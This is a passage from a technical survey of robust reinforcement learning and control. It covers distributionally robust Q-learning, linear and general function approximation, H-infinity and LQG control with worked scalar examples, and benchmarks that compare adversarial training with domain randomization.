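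Two later changes make the approach more practical. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) adds variance reduction, which uses a large batch to compute an accurate update at a reference table and then estimates only differences from that update. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) cuts off the levels at a fixed maximum for Kullback-Leibler and chi-square balls, which limits the batch size but leaves a small bias.

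### Several time scales along one trajectory

A simulator that can restart from any state is often unavailable, and the multilevel method throws each batch away after one update. Liang, Ma and Blanchet (2023), in *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, learn from one continuous trajectory for a family of sets that includes chi-square balls. The chi-square worst case has the dual form

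$$\max_\tau\Big\{\tau-\sqrt{(1+\rho)\,\textstyle\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\,\big(\tau-v(s')\big)_+^2}\Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The difficulty is the average under the square root. A learner can track it separately, at three speeds:

- The fastest updates keep running averages of $(\tau-v(s'))_+$ and of its square. These two numbers determine the slope of the dual expression in $\tau$.
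- Slower updates move $\tau$ uphill along that slope.
- The slowest updates move $Q(s,a)$ towards the target that the current $\tau$ and averages imply.

By the time a slow quantity has changed noticeably, the faster ones have settled. In the example with radius 0.04, $\tau$ settles near 25.9 and the average square near 378.6, which gives $25.88-\sqrt{1.04\times378.6}=6.04$, the value the closed formula gave earlier. The method stores four numbers per state-action pair and has several step sizes to tune, and its slowest updates must be small. Liang and colleagues also tried a version with neural networks on CartPole and LunarLander.

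| Method | Uncertainty set | Next states per update | Stored numbers per state-action pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | None | 1, from a trajectory | 1 |
| Contamination target | Contamination | 1, from a trajectory | 1 |
| Multilevel, $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$ | Kullback-Leibler | Infinitely many on average, from a simulator | 1 |
| Multilevel, $\varepsilon=0.6$ | Kullback-Leibler | 6 on average, from a simulator | 1 |
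| Several time scales | Chi-square and relatives | 1, from a trajectory | 4 |

### Projection onto features

When there are too many states to list, even a table of $Q$ values is too large. A common replacement is the linear approximation $v(s)\approx\phi(s)\cdot w$, where $\phi(s)$ is a short list of features of the state and $w$ is a list of weights. Tamar and co-authors used this approximation for robust planning in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Their projected robust value iteration applies the robust Bellman operator to the current approximation and then finds the weights that best fit the result, with each state counting in proportion to how often the policy visits it under the nominal kernel.

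The robust operator shrinks the largest error over all states, whereas the fit controls only an average error. Together, the two steps can magnify errors. Tamar and co-authors rule this out by requiring some $\beta<1$ with

$$\gamma\,p(s')\le\beta\,\bar p(s')\quad\text{for every next state and every } p \text{ in the set.}$$

The updates of two value functions then differ by at most $\beta$ times the average of their difference under the nominal model. Averaging over the states the policy visits under that model does not increase this bound, and neither does fitting the value function, so the error shrinks in every round.

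The condition is severe because it limits the adversary to raising any probability by a factor of less than $1/\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the breakdown probability of 0.2 can rise to at most 0.222. Letting it rise to 0.4 would require a discount factor below 0.5. The condition also excludes contamination and total variation sets whenever some next state is impossible under the nominal kernel. A Kullback-Leibler ball can violate it too, because even a small ball lets the adversary multiply the probability of a rare next state many times.

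For contamination sets, Wang and Zou avoid the condition by following the gradient of a smoothed error measure. Their method converges to a point where that gradient is zero, which may not be the best approximation. Each update requires a sum over all states.

### Linear models and d-rectangular sets

Another approach uses the factor models from the section on shared uncertainty, in which known features $\phi_i(s,a)$ mix $d$ factors into every next-state distribution. The literature on linear models calls their r-rectangular sets d-rectangular. If the adversary may change factor $i$ within a ball $\mathcal U_i$, and the reward is also linear in the features, with coefficients $\theta_i$, the robust action values are

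$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\Big[\theta_i+\gamma\min_{\mu\in\mathcal U_i}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v(s')\Big].$$

The learner needs only $d$ worst-case numbers. For total variation balls, it can regress the capped values $\min(v(s'),\alpha)$ on the features. The $i$-th coefficient then estimates the capped average under factor $i$, and the learner chooses the best cap for each factor. The regression averages over many observations, which removes most of the single-sample bias. With a separate ball around each state-action pair, the worst case would generally not be linear in the features.

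Ma, Liang and Blanchet (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, studied robust learning from historical data with linear approximation. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, report later bounds for total variation sets of order $d\ell\min\{\ell,1/\rho\}\sqrt K$ for $K$ episodes of $\ell$ steps, within a factor $\sqrt\ell$ of the lower bound. These bounds do not grow with the number of states, but they rely on the assumption that a few known features describe every transition, which is hard to check in practice.

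### Learning the dual variable

Robust fitted Q-iteration, from Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, allows general function classes such as neural networks and learns only from a fixed dataset. It uses total variation balls and assumes a fail state, with value zero, that the process cannot leave. The total variation dual from the previous section then becomes

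$$\max_\eta\Big\{(1-\rho)\,\eta-\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\,\big(\eta-v(s')\big)_+\Big\}.$$

For a fixed $\eta$, the expression in braces is an ordinary average over next states, so one sample estimates it without bias. The bias comes from choosing $\eta$ separately for every sample. In the example with $\rho=0.1$, the best $\eta$ is 10, and the three draws give 9, 5 and −1, with an expected value of exactly 5.8. The naive learner, which chose the best $\eta$ after each draw, got 9, 5.4 and 0.

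Solving for $\eta$ at every state-action pair is impossible in a large problem, so Panaganti and colleagues learn it as a function $g(s,a)$. Each round has two regressions.

1. Choose the $g$ that minimizes the average of $(g(s,a)-v(s'))_+-(1-\rho)\,g(s,a)$ over the dataset.
2. Fit the new $Q$ to the targets $r+\gamma\big[(1-\rho)\,g(s,a)-(g(s,a)-v(s'))_+\big]$.

The guarantee requires data that cover the state-action pairs any policy would visit under the nominal kernel, and a function class that can approximately represent the robust update of each of its members. Panaganti and colleagues report better performance than existing methods on standard control benchmarks.

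The fail state removes the need to search for the least valuable state, a search that is infeasible in a large problem. A follow-up, *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (2024), penalizes the adversary by $\lambda$ per unit of total variation instead of limiting it to a ball, and adds newly collected interactions to the dataset. Its target simplifies to the reward plus the next value capped at a learned level. When the lowest value is zero, the best cap is $\lambda$, because moving probability away from a state benefits the adversary exactly when the state is worth more than $\lambda$. In the example, $\lambda=8$ gives $0.5\times8+0.3\times6=5.8$.

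### Robust natural actor-critic

Q-learning has to maximize over actions at every step, which is difficult when actions are continuous, such as motor torques. Actor-critic methods instead train a policy (the actor) together with an estimate of its value (the critic). Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, argue that the usual uncertainty sets keep robust methods from scaling to large problems, because they require a dual variable for each state or a minimum over all states. They choose sets whose worst case is easy to estimate.

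The first is the double-sampling set. The simulator draws two next states from the same state and action, and the adversary may shift weight between them. The target is

$$r+\gamma\Big[\tfrac12\big(v(s_1')+v(s_2')\big)-\delta\,\big|v(s_1')-v(s_2')\big|\Big].$$

In the example, the average gap between two draws is 3.92, so $\delta=0.1$ gives a mean of 6.41. Two draws gave the same mean for the Kullback-Leibler ball, where it was biased. Here it is correct by definition, because Zhou and colleagues define the set so that this target is unbiased. The set is hard to interpret as a range of physical errors. It also has no effect if the next state is certain, since both draws then coincide, so the simulator must contain some randomness.

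With linear features, the critic converges if $\delta<(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, which follows from the condition of Tamar and co-authors. This bound is 0.056 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.005 at $\gamma=0.99$. But for sets based on f-divergences, Zhou and colleagues find that a small radius does not guarantee convergence in general.

The second set measures the distance between two distributions by how much the mean of a linear function of the features can differ between them. For a small radius $\delta$, the worst-case mean is the nominal mean minus $\delta\|w\|$, where $w$ contains all the critic's weights except the constant term. When the critic is a neural network, the method penalizes all weights except the final bias.

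This penalty is the same for every state and action, so it doesn't change the best policy if the features represent the values exactly. The same is true of a small norm ball with a common radius. Any gain in robustness must come from how the penalty affects training, probably because smaller weights give a smoother value function.

The actor uses natural policy gradients, which measure the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change. With linear approximation, the method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples if the actor's step sizes grow geometrically and $\epsilon^{-3}$ if they stay constant. Zhou and colleagues prefer constant step sizes in practice. With more general policy classes, the method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples. In every case, an error remains that depends on how well the chosen functions represent the true values and policies.

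Zhou and colleagues trained policies for three simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah) and tested them under changed conditions. Standard policy-based methods lost much of their performance, while the robust versions maintained theirs. A TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, also reached its destination with the robust method under adversarial disturbances that made the non-robust policies fail. The robust training improved behaviour in these tests, but the tests don't separate the effect of the uncertainty set from that of ordinary regularization. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) applies the same weight penalty to problems with safety constraints and reports better performance than an earlier method, with little computing time.

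### General function approximation since 2025

Recent work moves away from linear features. *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) treats continuous states and actions with Wasserstein, total variation, Kullback-Leibler or chi-square balls. The method fits a diffusion model, a type of generative network, to recorded transitions once and then uses it as the simulator. This brings a model back, but one that produces samples instead of a table of probabilities. The critic estimates the worst case from those samples through the dual formulas, and a second generative network represents the policy. Huang and colleagues stress that ordinary regression does not remove the bias from replacing the nominal distribution with a fitted one, so their bounds keep it as a separate term. The work is purely theoretical. DR-SAC, a related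 method they cite, also learns a generative model of the dynamics and combines it with a Kullback-Leibler ball and entropy regularization.

A learner that collects its own data has to explore, and in small problems the amount of exploration it needs depends on the number of states and actions. For general function classes, theorists use a complexity measure such as the Bellman-Eluder dimension. This is roughly the number of times in a row that a function can fit all earlier situations well and still be badly wrong about the next one. A robust version of this measure now exists for single agents, and it gives a bound on robust regret that does not depend on the number of states.

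Ghosh and colleagues extend this approach to several agents with different goals. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million. In their model, every agent has its own uncertainty set and prepares for its own worst case. The algorithm, RoMEX-φ, learns a dual function for each agent, much as robust fitted Q-iteration does, and uses it to score candidate joint policies. The agents then play an equilibrium of a game whose payoffs penalize candidates that fit past data badly.

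The regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$, apart from the dual functions' approximation error. The main factor is a robust decoupling coefficient, which measures how much a good fit to past data limits the error for joint policies the agents have not yet tried. The number of states and joint actions does not appear explicitly. But the result is useful only if the coefficient is small, which is hard to check for neural networks. The uncertainty sets also exclude next states that never occur in training, and total variation sets need an additional assumption, for the reasons given in the previous section.

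In a test on a game with total variation uncertainty, RoMEX-φ held up much better than its non-robust counterpart when the transitions changed, and it came close to an exact robust method that uses tables. The exact method only works in games small enough for tables, so the test doesn't show how well the approximation works in the large problems Ghosh and colleagues designed it for.

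## Robust linear control and H-infinity as the continuous case

A learner usually has to approximate the robust value function when there are infinitely many states. Linear systems with quadratic costs are an exception, because their robust value function has an exact formula. Control engineers worked out the theory for this case in the 1980s under the name H-infinity control, before the 2005 articles on robust decision processes. Its adversary chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind on an aircraft, instead of transition probabilities.

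### The linear-quadratic regulator

The state $x_t$ is now a vector of real numbers, such as positions and speeds, and so is the control $u_t$. The system follows

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

where the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe its dynamics and $w_t$ is random noise with mean zero. Each step costs $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$, so $Q$ sets the price of being away from the target state, zero, and $R$ sets the price of control. The linear-quadratic regulator is the controller that minimizes the average cost per step. Since this section deals with costs, the controller minimizes and the adversary maximizes.

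The optimal future cost from state $x$ is $x^\top Px$ plus a constant, and the Bellman equation reduces to an equation for the matrix $P$, the Riccati equation:

$$P=Q+A^\top PA-A^\top PB\,(R+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA.$$

The best control is $u=-Kx$ with the gain $K=(R+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA$.

The simplest example has a single number as its state, $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$, and costs $x_t^2+u_t^2$ per step. Without control, the noise would accumulate forever. The Riccati equation becomes $P=1+P/(1+P)$, or $P^2=P+1$, which gives $P=1.618$ and a gain of $K=0.618$, so the regulator removes 61.8% of the deviation at every step. The noise variance does not affect the gain. With variance 1, the average cost is 1.618 per step.

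### Doyle's counterexample

A regulator tolerates some error in its model. In continuous time, a regulator that measures the full state stays stable even if the control's actual effect is only slightly more than half as strong as modeled, or any number of times stronger.

Often the controller only has noisy measurements of part of the state. If all the noise is Gaussian, the best controller estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which combines the model's predictions with the measurements, and applies the regulator's gain to the estimate. This is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG control has no guaranteed margin for error.

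Doyle's example has two states, one control and one measurement. Let $q$ be the weight on the state cost, with the price of control fixed at 1, and let $\sigma$ be the intensity of the noise acting on the system. If the control acts $m$ times as strongly as the model assumes, the system is unstable whenever

$$m>1+\frac{1}{\big(2+\sqrt{4+q}\big)\big(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}\big)}.$$

For $q=\sigma=1$, a control effect 5.6% stronger than modelled makes the system unstable. If both are 1,000, 0.09% is enough. The filter predicts the state using the modelled effect of the control, so an error in that effect also corrupts the estimate the regulator acts on. Doyle noted that engineers often lowered the penalty on control or assumed more system noise, hoping to make the design less sensitive, but these changes shrink the margin.

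### The H-infinity game

Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, describe H-infinity control as a response to findings like Doyle's. It drops the assumption that $w_t$ is random noise with a known distribution. Instead, $w_t$ may be any sequence with finite energy $\sum_t|w_t|^2$. A system that starts at zero should then satisfy

$$\sum_t\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\big)\;\le\;g^2\sum_t|w_t|^2$$

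for every such sequence. The smallest $g$ for which this holds is the H-infinity norm of the controlled system, so $g^2$ limits how much cost each unit of disturbance energy can cause.

One can treat this requirement as a game, as Başar and Bernhard do in their 1995 book on the subject. The adversary chooses the disturbances and pays $g^2$ per unit of energy:

$$\min_u\max_w\;\sum_t\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t-g^2|w_t|^2\big).$$

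If the adversary cannot make a profit against a controller from the zero state, the controller satisfies the inequality above.

The value of the game is again quadratic, $x^\top Px$. Let $\tilde P=P+P(g^2I-P)^{-1}P$, which is $P$ increased by what the adversary can add in one step. The solution satisfies

$$K=(R+B^\top\tilde PB)^{-1}B^\top\tilde PA,\qquad P=Q+K^\top RK+(A-BK)^\top\tilde P(A-BK).$$

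Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, give two conditions under which a gain $K$ meets the limit. The matrix $g^2I-P$ must be positive definite, and the system must remain stable when the adversary plays its best response. If the first condition fails, the adversary gains at least as much from a larger disturbance as it loses to the penalty, so nothing limits how large a disturbance it chooses. As $g$ grows, the penalty drives the disturbance toward zero and the equations approach those of the ordinary regulator.

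### The scalar example

In the scalar example, let $y=x+u$ be the next state before the disturbance. The adversary maximizes $P(y+w)^2-g^2w^2$. If $g^2>P$, its best choice is $w=Py/(g^2-P)$, which always pushes the state further away from zero, and $\tilde P=g^2P/(g^2-P)$. The controller then chooses $u$ to minimize $u^2+\tilde P(x+u)^2$, and the equations reduce to

$$P=1+K,\qquad P^2-P=\frac{g^2}{g^2-1}.$$

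At $g^2=2$ the solution is $P=2$, so the condition $g^2>P$ narrowly fails. Therefore no controller can keep the cost below twice the energy of the disturbance.

| Price $g^2$ | Gain $K$ | Average cost under noise of variance 1 | Highest cost per unit of disturbance energy | Largest true coefficient on $x$ that stays stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.62 | 1.618 |
| 4 | 0.758 | 1.673 | 2.74 | 1.758 |
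| 2.5 | 0.884 | 1.806 | 2.28 | 1.884 |
| 2 (limit) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The third column is $(1+K^2)/(2K-K^2)$ and the fourth is $1+1/K^2$. The worst disturbance is a constant push. For example, $w=1$ holds the state at $1/K$, where the control cancels the push, and each step costs $1+1/K^2$. A higher gain keeps the state closer to zero under this push.

At $g^2=4$, the cost under ordinary noise rises by only 3.4%, while the highest cost per unit of disturbance energy falls by 24%. Going from there to the limit adds another 20% to the ordinary cost and lowers the highest cost by a further 27%.

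For the last column, suppose that the true coefficient on $x$ is $a$ instead of 1. Then each step multiplies the state by $a-K$, so the system is stable if $a$ lies between $K-1$ and $K+1$, an interval of width 2 for any $K$. The ordinary regulator tolerates coefficients from −0.382 to 1.618, and the limiting robust one from 0 to 2. Robustness therefore centres the range on the estimate of 1 but doesn't widen it.

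### Exact matches with robust decision processes

The game is a robust decision process in which the adversary chooses a new disturbance at every step and is penalized for the disturbance's energy instead of being confined to a ball. Dynamic programming therefore applies, as it does for rectangular sets. In a linear system with quadratic cost that starts at zero, unlike in a finite process, doubling every disturbance multiplies both the energy and the cost by four. The highest ratio of cost to energy is therefore the same for every total energy budget, so a fixed penalty per unit of energy also gives the exact worst case for a budget shared across all steps.

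The match is also exact for risk-sensitive control, which Jacobson proposed for linear systems in 1973 and Whittle later extended. This controller minimizes

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{2}{\beta T}\log\mathbb E\exp\Big[\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\big)\Big].$$

For small $\beta$, this is approximately the average cost plus $\beta/4$ times the variance of the total cost per step. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 and $\beta=1/g^2$, the best gain is the same as in the game.

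This follows from the earlier equivalence between exponential utility and a penalty on Kullback-Leibler divergence. Shifting the mean of the noise by $w$ produces a divergence of $w^2/2$, so at $2g^2$ per unit of divergence, the penalty for the shift is $g^2w^2$. The adversary also increases the variance of the noise, which raises the cost but does not change the best gain.

Glover and Doyle showed in 1988 that only stabilizing controllers with an H-infinity norm below $1/\sqrt\beta$ have a finite exponential cost. In the scalar example, the ordinary regulator's exponential cost becomes infinite at $\beta=0.276$, and no controller keeps it finite once $\beta$ reaches $0.5$. The cost becomes infinite because its exponential grows faster than the probability of large disturbances shrinks.

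In economics, Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent built a theory of decision makers who distrust their own models on the same penalty.

### Fixed but unknown matrices

Zames's 1966 small-gain theorem connects the disturbances in the game to the model errors in the last column of the scalar table. If the H-infinity norm is below $g$, the system stays stable under any stable model error that turns the state and control into an extra disturbance with gain below $1/g$. If the true coefficients on $x$ and $u$ are $1+\delta_a$ and $1+\delta_b$, the extra disturbance is $\delta_ax+\delta_bu$, so the system stays stable if $\sqrt{\delta_a^2+\delta_b^2}<1/g$.

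For the limiting gain of 1, this guarantee allows errors of size up to 0.707. This limit is exact if both coefficients may be wrong, because with coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5 the state no longer shrinks. If only the coefficient on $x$ is uncertain, the state still shrinks for any error smaller than 1, so the guarantee is too cautious.

Uncertainty is called structured when we know where an error can enter, or that the error is a constant number. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, point out that small-gain methods give an exact solution to the design problem when the error can be any linear, time-invariant feedback of limited size. If the error has more structure, specialized methods such as the structured singular value are much less cautious, but they are intractable to compute in general, although good heuristics exist. Uncertainty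 shared between states causes a similar difficulty, since an unknown entry of $A$ affects the transition out of every state.

A fixed unknown matrix is also less dangerous than one that can change at every step. Suppose a system without control has two components. Under one matrix, the first component becomes 1.5 times the old second component and the second becomes zero. Under the other, the second becomes 1.5 times the old first and the first becomes zero. Either matrix alone brings the state to zero within two steps, and under any fixed mixture of the two the state decays to zero. But an adversary who alternates between them takes $(1,0)$ to $(0,1.5)$ and then to $(2.25,0)$, so the state grows without limit. A design that guards against changes at every step would therefore treat this system as unstable, even if its matrix never changes.

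### Learning a controller from estimated dynamics

Dean and colleagues applied robust control to a system whose matrices are unknown, in a method they call Coarse-ID control:

1. Run the system several times from the zero state with random controls, and estimate $A$ and $B$ by least squares.
2. Bound the errors of the estimates by $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$.
3. Design a controller that is stable for every system within these bounds and has a low guaranteed cost.

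*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents these same steps as a general approach to learning control, with a guarantee that holds if the true system lies in the estimated set.

For the second step, Dean and colleagues prove that with $N$ independent runs, $n$ states and $p$ controls, the error in $B$ is at most

$$16\,\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_u}\sqrt{\frac{(n+2p)\log(36/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_u$ are the standard deviations of the noise and of the random controls. The constants make the bound useless for small experiments. In their test system, with three states, three controls and both standard deviations equal to 1, the 95% guarantee requires at least 119 runs, and it then allows an error of about 11 in a matrix of size 1. In practice they use the bootstrap, which simulates new datasets from the estimated model and measures how much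 the estimates vary. With enough runs, its error estimates were about twice the true errors.

The third step is intractable to solve exactly because the error is a fixed but unknown matrix, so Dean and colleagues minimize an upper bound. Let $\eta$ be a limit on how much the model errors, fed back through the controlled system, can amplify a signal. If $\eta<1$, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability, and the square root of the average cost is at most $1/(1-\eta)$ times its value on the estimated model. For the ordinary regulator in the scalar example, an error of 0.2 in the coefficient on $x$ gives $\eta=0.32$. The bound on the increase in the square root of the cost is then 48%, and the actual increase is 14%.

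If the estimates are accurate enough, the square root of the resulting controller's cost exceeds its minimum by a fraction of at most $5(\epsilon_A+\epsilon_B\|K_*\|)M$, where $K_*$ is the optimal gain and $M$ measures how strongly the optimally controlled system amplifies disturbances. In the scalar example, knowing both coefficients to within 0.01 limits the excess to 13%. The excess shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

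In the test system, each state grows by 1% per step without control, and state costs are only a thousandth of control costs. Dean and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times, and the ordinary regulator computed from estimates based on 60 runs of six steps stabilized the true system only about 80 times. The high control cost probably explains the failures. For a single state with these numbers, the best regulator multiplies the state by 0.968 per step, so underestimating the growth coefficient by a little over 0.03 can make the system unstable.

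When the ordinary regulator stabilized the system, it often had a lower cost than the robust controllers. But it fails without warning, whereas the robust method finds no solution if the uncertainty is too large. Much of the robust controllers' extra cost came from optimizing the upper bound. In another version, Dean and colleagues fixed the limit on $\eta$ at 0.999 and minimized the cost on the estimated model, so the robust constraint only ensured stability. These controllers performed nearly ten times better than the ones that optimized the bound, but they had no bound on how much data this version needs.

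Their method uses only the size of the model error, although the error is also linear and the same at every step. They expect that using these facts would give considerably less cautious controllers.

### Policy gradients that keep the guarantee

In an early attempt at robust reinforcement learning, Morimoto and Doya used the H-infinity game to train a controller against an adversary that produced the disturbances. Zhang and colleagues asked whether gradient steps on the gain $K$ can preserve the H-infinity guarantee throughout training.

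For the ordinary regulator, the cost goes to infinity as the system approaches instability, so small steps that lower the cost keep the system stable. The robust problem lacks this barrier. In the scalar example with $g^2=4$, only gains between 0.577 and 1.214 meet the limit. The exponential cost is 2.32 at the best gain, 0.758, and rises only to 3.44 as the gain falls to 0.577. Below 0.577 it is infinite, so a step that is slightly too long can leave the safe range after only a small rise in cost.

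Zhang and colleagues prove that the natural policy gradient and the Gauss-Newton method never leave the range if their step sizes stay below a fixed limit. Both methods converge to the best gain, although the problem is not convex. At its largest step size, the Gauss-Newton method amounts to policy iteration, which computes $\tilde P$ for the current gain and then takes the best response to it. In the example, this moves the gain from 0.6 to 0.8, then to 0.760 and 0.758.

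The proof requires a starting controller that already meets the H-infinity limit, which may be hard to find for an unknown system. Zhang and colleagues could not show that plain gradient steps keep the controller within this limit, although these steps are the easiest to estimate from data. They use the connection to the game between controller and adversary for a version of the natural gradient that learns without a model.

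### Uncertain noise distributions

Taşkesen and colleagues assume that $A$ and $B$ are known, but the distributions of the noise and of the measurement errors are not. An adversary picks each distribution from a Wasserstein ball around a Gaussian, but the noise and errors must have mean zero and be independent of each other. This adversary is weaker than the one in the H-infinity game, because it cannot make the disturbance depend on the state. If the controller sees the state exactly, the adversary does not affect the best gain, which is 0.618 in the scalar example whatever the variance. The distributions affect the best controller only when it has to estimate the state.

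The best controller is still linear in the measurements, and the worst distribution is Gaussian, although the balls contain many other distributions. The proof bounds the value of the game from both sides:

- For the upper bound, only linear controllers are allowed, and the adversary may use every distribution whose covariance is close enough to the nominal one. The cost then depends only on covariances.
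- For the lower bound, the adversary may use only Gaussian distributions. The best response is then an ordinary LQG controller, which is linear.

For Gaussians, the Wasserstein distance depends only on the covariances, so the two bounds involve the same finite problem with the minimum and maximum in opposite order. A minimax theorem shows that the two bounds are equal.

In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance between two zero-mean Gaussians is the difference between their standard deviations. Suppose that in the scalar example the controller measures $x$ with an error of standard deviation 1 and the system noise also has standard deviation 1. In the long run, the Kalman filter corrects its prediction by 62% of the difference between measurement and prediction. If the uncertainty set for the measurement error has radius 0.5, the adversary can raise the error's standard deviation to 1.5,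 and the filter then corrects by 48%. If both standard deviations rise by the same factor, the controller does not change.

Taşkesen and colleagues find the worst covariances by repeatedly solving an ordinary LQG problem and moving the covariances in the direction that raises its cost fastest. In tests with ten states, this was faster than a commercial solver at every horizon. The method does not yet cover uncertain system matrices, the kind of error that Doyle studied, and they name this as an important extension.

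*Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Gaussian Regulator with Stationary Distributions* (2024) finds the same structure for noise whose distribution does not change over time. The controller is an ordinary regulator with a Kalman filter, designed for the worst-case Gaussian noise, and its guarantee also covers the non-Gaussian distributions in the set. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) extends the optimality of linear controllers from Wasserstein balls to other uncertainty sets.

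## What uncertainty-set planning can and cannot do for the safety of learning agents

Engineers use robust methods because agents that do well in a simulator often fail outside it. If the true kernel lies in the uncertainty set, a policy's robust value is a lower bound on its average return. This bound is useful only if the reward function measures what we care about. A neural network that approximates the robust value gives only an estimate of this bound.

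For sa-rectangular sets, a policy's robust value is a lower bound on its expected return even if the environment changes its probabilities at every step in response to the whole history, as long as each distribution stays in the set. This holds because the policy's robust value function $\hat v$ satisfies $\hat v(s)\le r(s,a)+\gamma\,p\cdot\hat v$ for the action $a$ that the policy takes in $s$ and for every distribution $p$ in the set, so one can apply the inequality at every step with a different $p$. A set that links the states does not give this guarantee. In the earlier example with one unknown probability shared by two states, the best policy guarantees 0.25, but it earns −0.25 if the probability differs between the states.

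### Changed dynamics

The guarantee directly covers a change in the dynamics if the uncertainty set contains that change. Most large-scale methods approximate the robust objective by training against an adversary. The usual alternative is domain randomization, which draws simulator parameters such as masses and friction at random and maximizes the average return over them.

In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on simulated robots. In the hardest setting, three physical parameters could vary widely. For the one-legged Hopper, for example, friction ranged from 0.1 to 3 times its usual value. They trained each method for five million steps with ten random seeds and tested the policies on a grid of parameter values. The table averages results over five robots, scaled so that the ordinary algorithm TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3, which trains against the worst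 parameters, scores 1.

| Method | Disturbance during training | Worst case | Average over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | Random parameters | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | Parameters chosen by an adversary | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | Forces chosen by an adversary | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | Agent's actions mixed with an adversary's | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 did best in the worst case and domain randomization did best on average, as their objectives suggest. But on one robot, HalfCheetah, domain randomization matched M2TD3 in the worst case, and RARL was worse on average than training with no disturbance. The worst-case gap between M2TD3 and domain randomization was less than half the spread between seeds, so that ranking is uncertain. The test also favours M2TD3, because its training adversary chose from the parameters that the test varied.

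*RRLS* left out methods that learn from the nominal model alone, such as those in the sections on learning, because they generally do not scale to such tasks. A newer benchmark, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), includes one of them, robust fitted Q-iteration. It compares 14 robust algorithms, counting domain randomization as robust, with 6 standard ones under 220 perturbations. On a scale where 100 is a fixed reference return, the robust group's lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest shifts to 5.1 under the strongest, and both groups' scores fell markedly.

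Part of that lead comes from stronger underlying algorithms. The average online method gained about 6 points over the algorithm it was built on. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset gained between −0.1 and 3.8 points, and only the largest gain was clearly above zero. Methods did not reliably do best on the shift they were designed for. One trained against false observations also led on disturbed actions, though it had about five million training steps, compared with two million for its standard counterpart.

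Random testing can also make a policy look safer than it is. In *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, a language model that saw the task, the state and the reward chose false observations for a walking robot. The false observations lowered the robot's return more than random noise from the same range did. The benchmark's robust baselines also had trouble. One built for changing dynamics lost much of its performance when gravity and wind varied.

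Randomization also has limits. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that it helps when the real system lies within or near the training variations, but that too much variation makes a policy conservative even on the nominal robot. Large uncertainty sets have the same drawback. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested three algorithms on 18 tasks with five levels of randomization breadth. All three could benefit, but the effect depended on the task, the breadth and the test conditions.

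*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares randomization with robust control theoretically, for linear systems. It proves that a well-chosen randomization reaches the best possible rate of improvement as data accumulate. It also tightens the bound on the excess cost of robust control with $N$ samples from order $1/\sqrt N$ to order $1/N$, but with a larger constant than for randomization. The paper conjectures that the larger constant is fundamental and comes from the caution of robust control. If so, a designer who cares about average cost and has plenty of data should probably randomize, while one who needs a bound for every system in the set still has to plan for the worst case.

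Researchers have applied the same idea to language-model agents that call software tools. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), training a small model on perturbed tasks recovered about 27% of the performance it lost to run-time tool errors, although the training contained no such errors. Total failures fell from 808 to 702, but the share with a wrong call rather than a missing one rose from 53% to 66%, so the number of wrong calls rose from about 428 to 462. The more robust agent could therefore be more dangerous where a wrong call does more harm than no call.

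### States that the training data never showed

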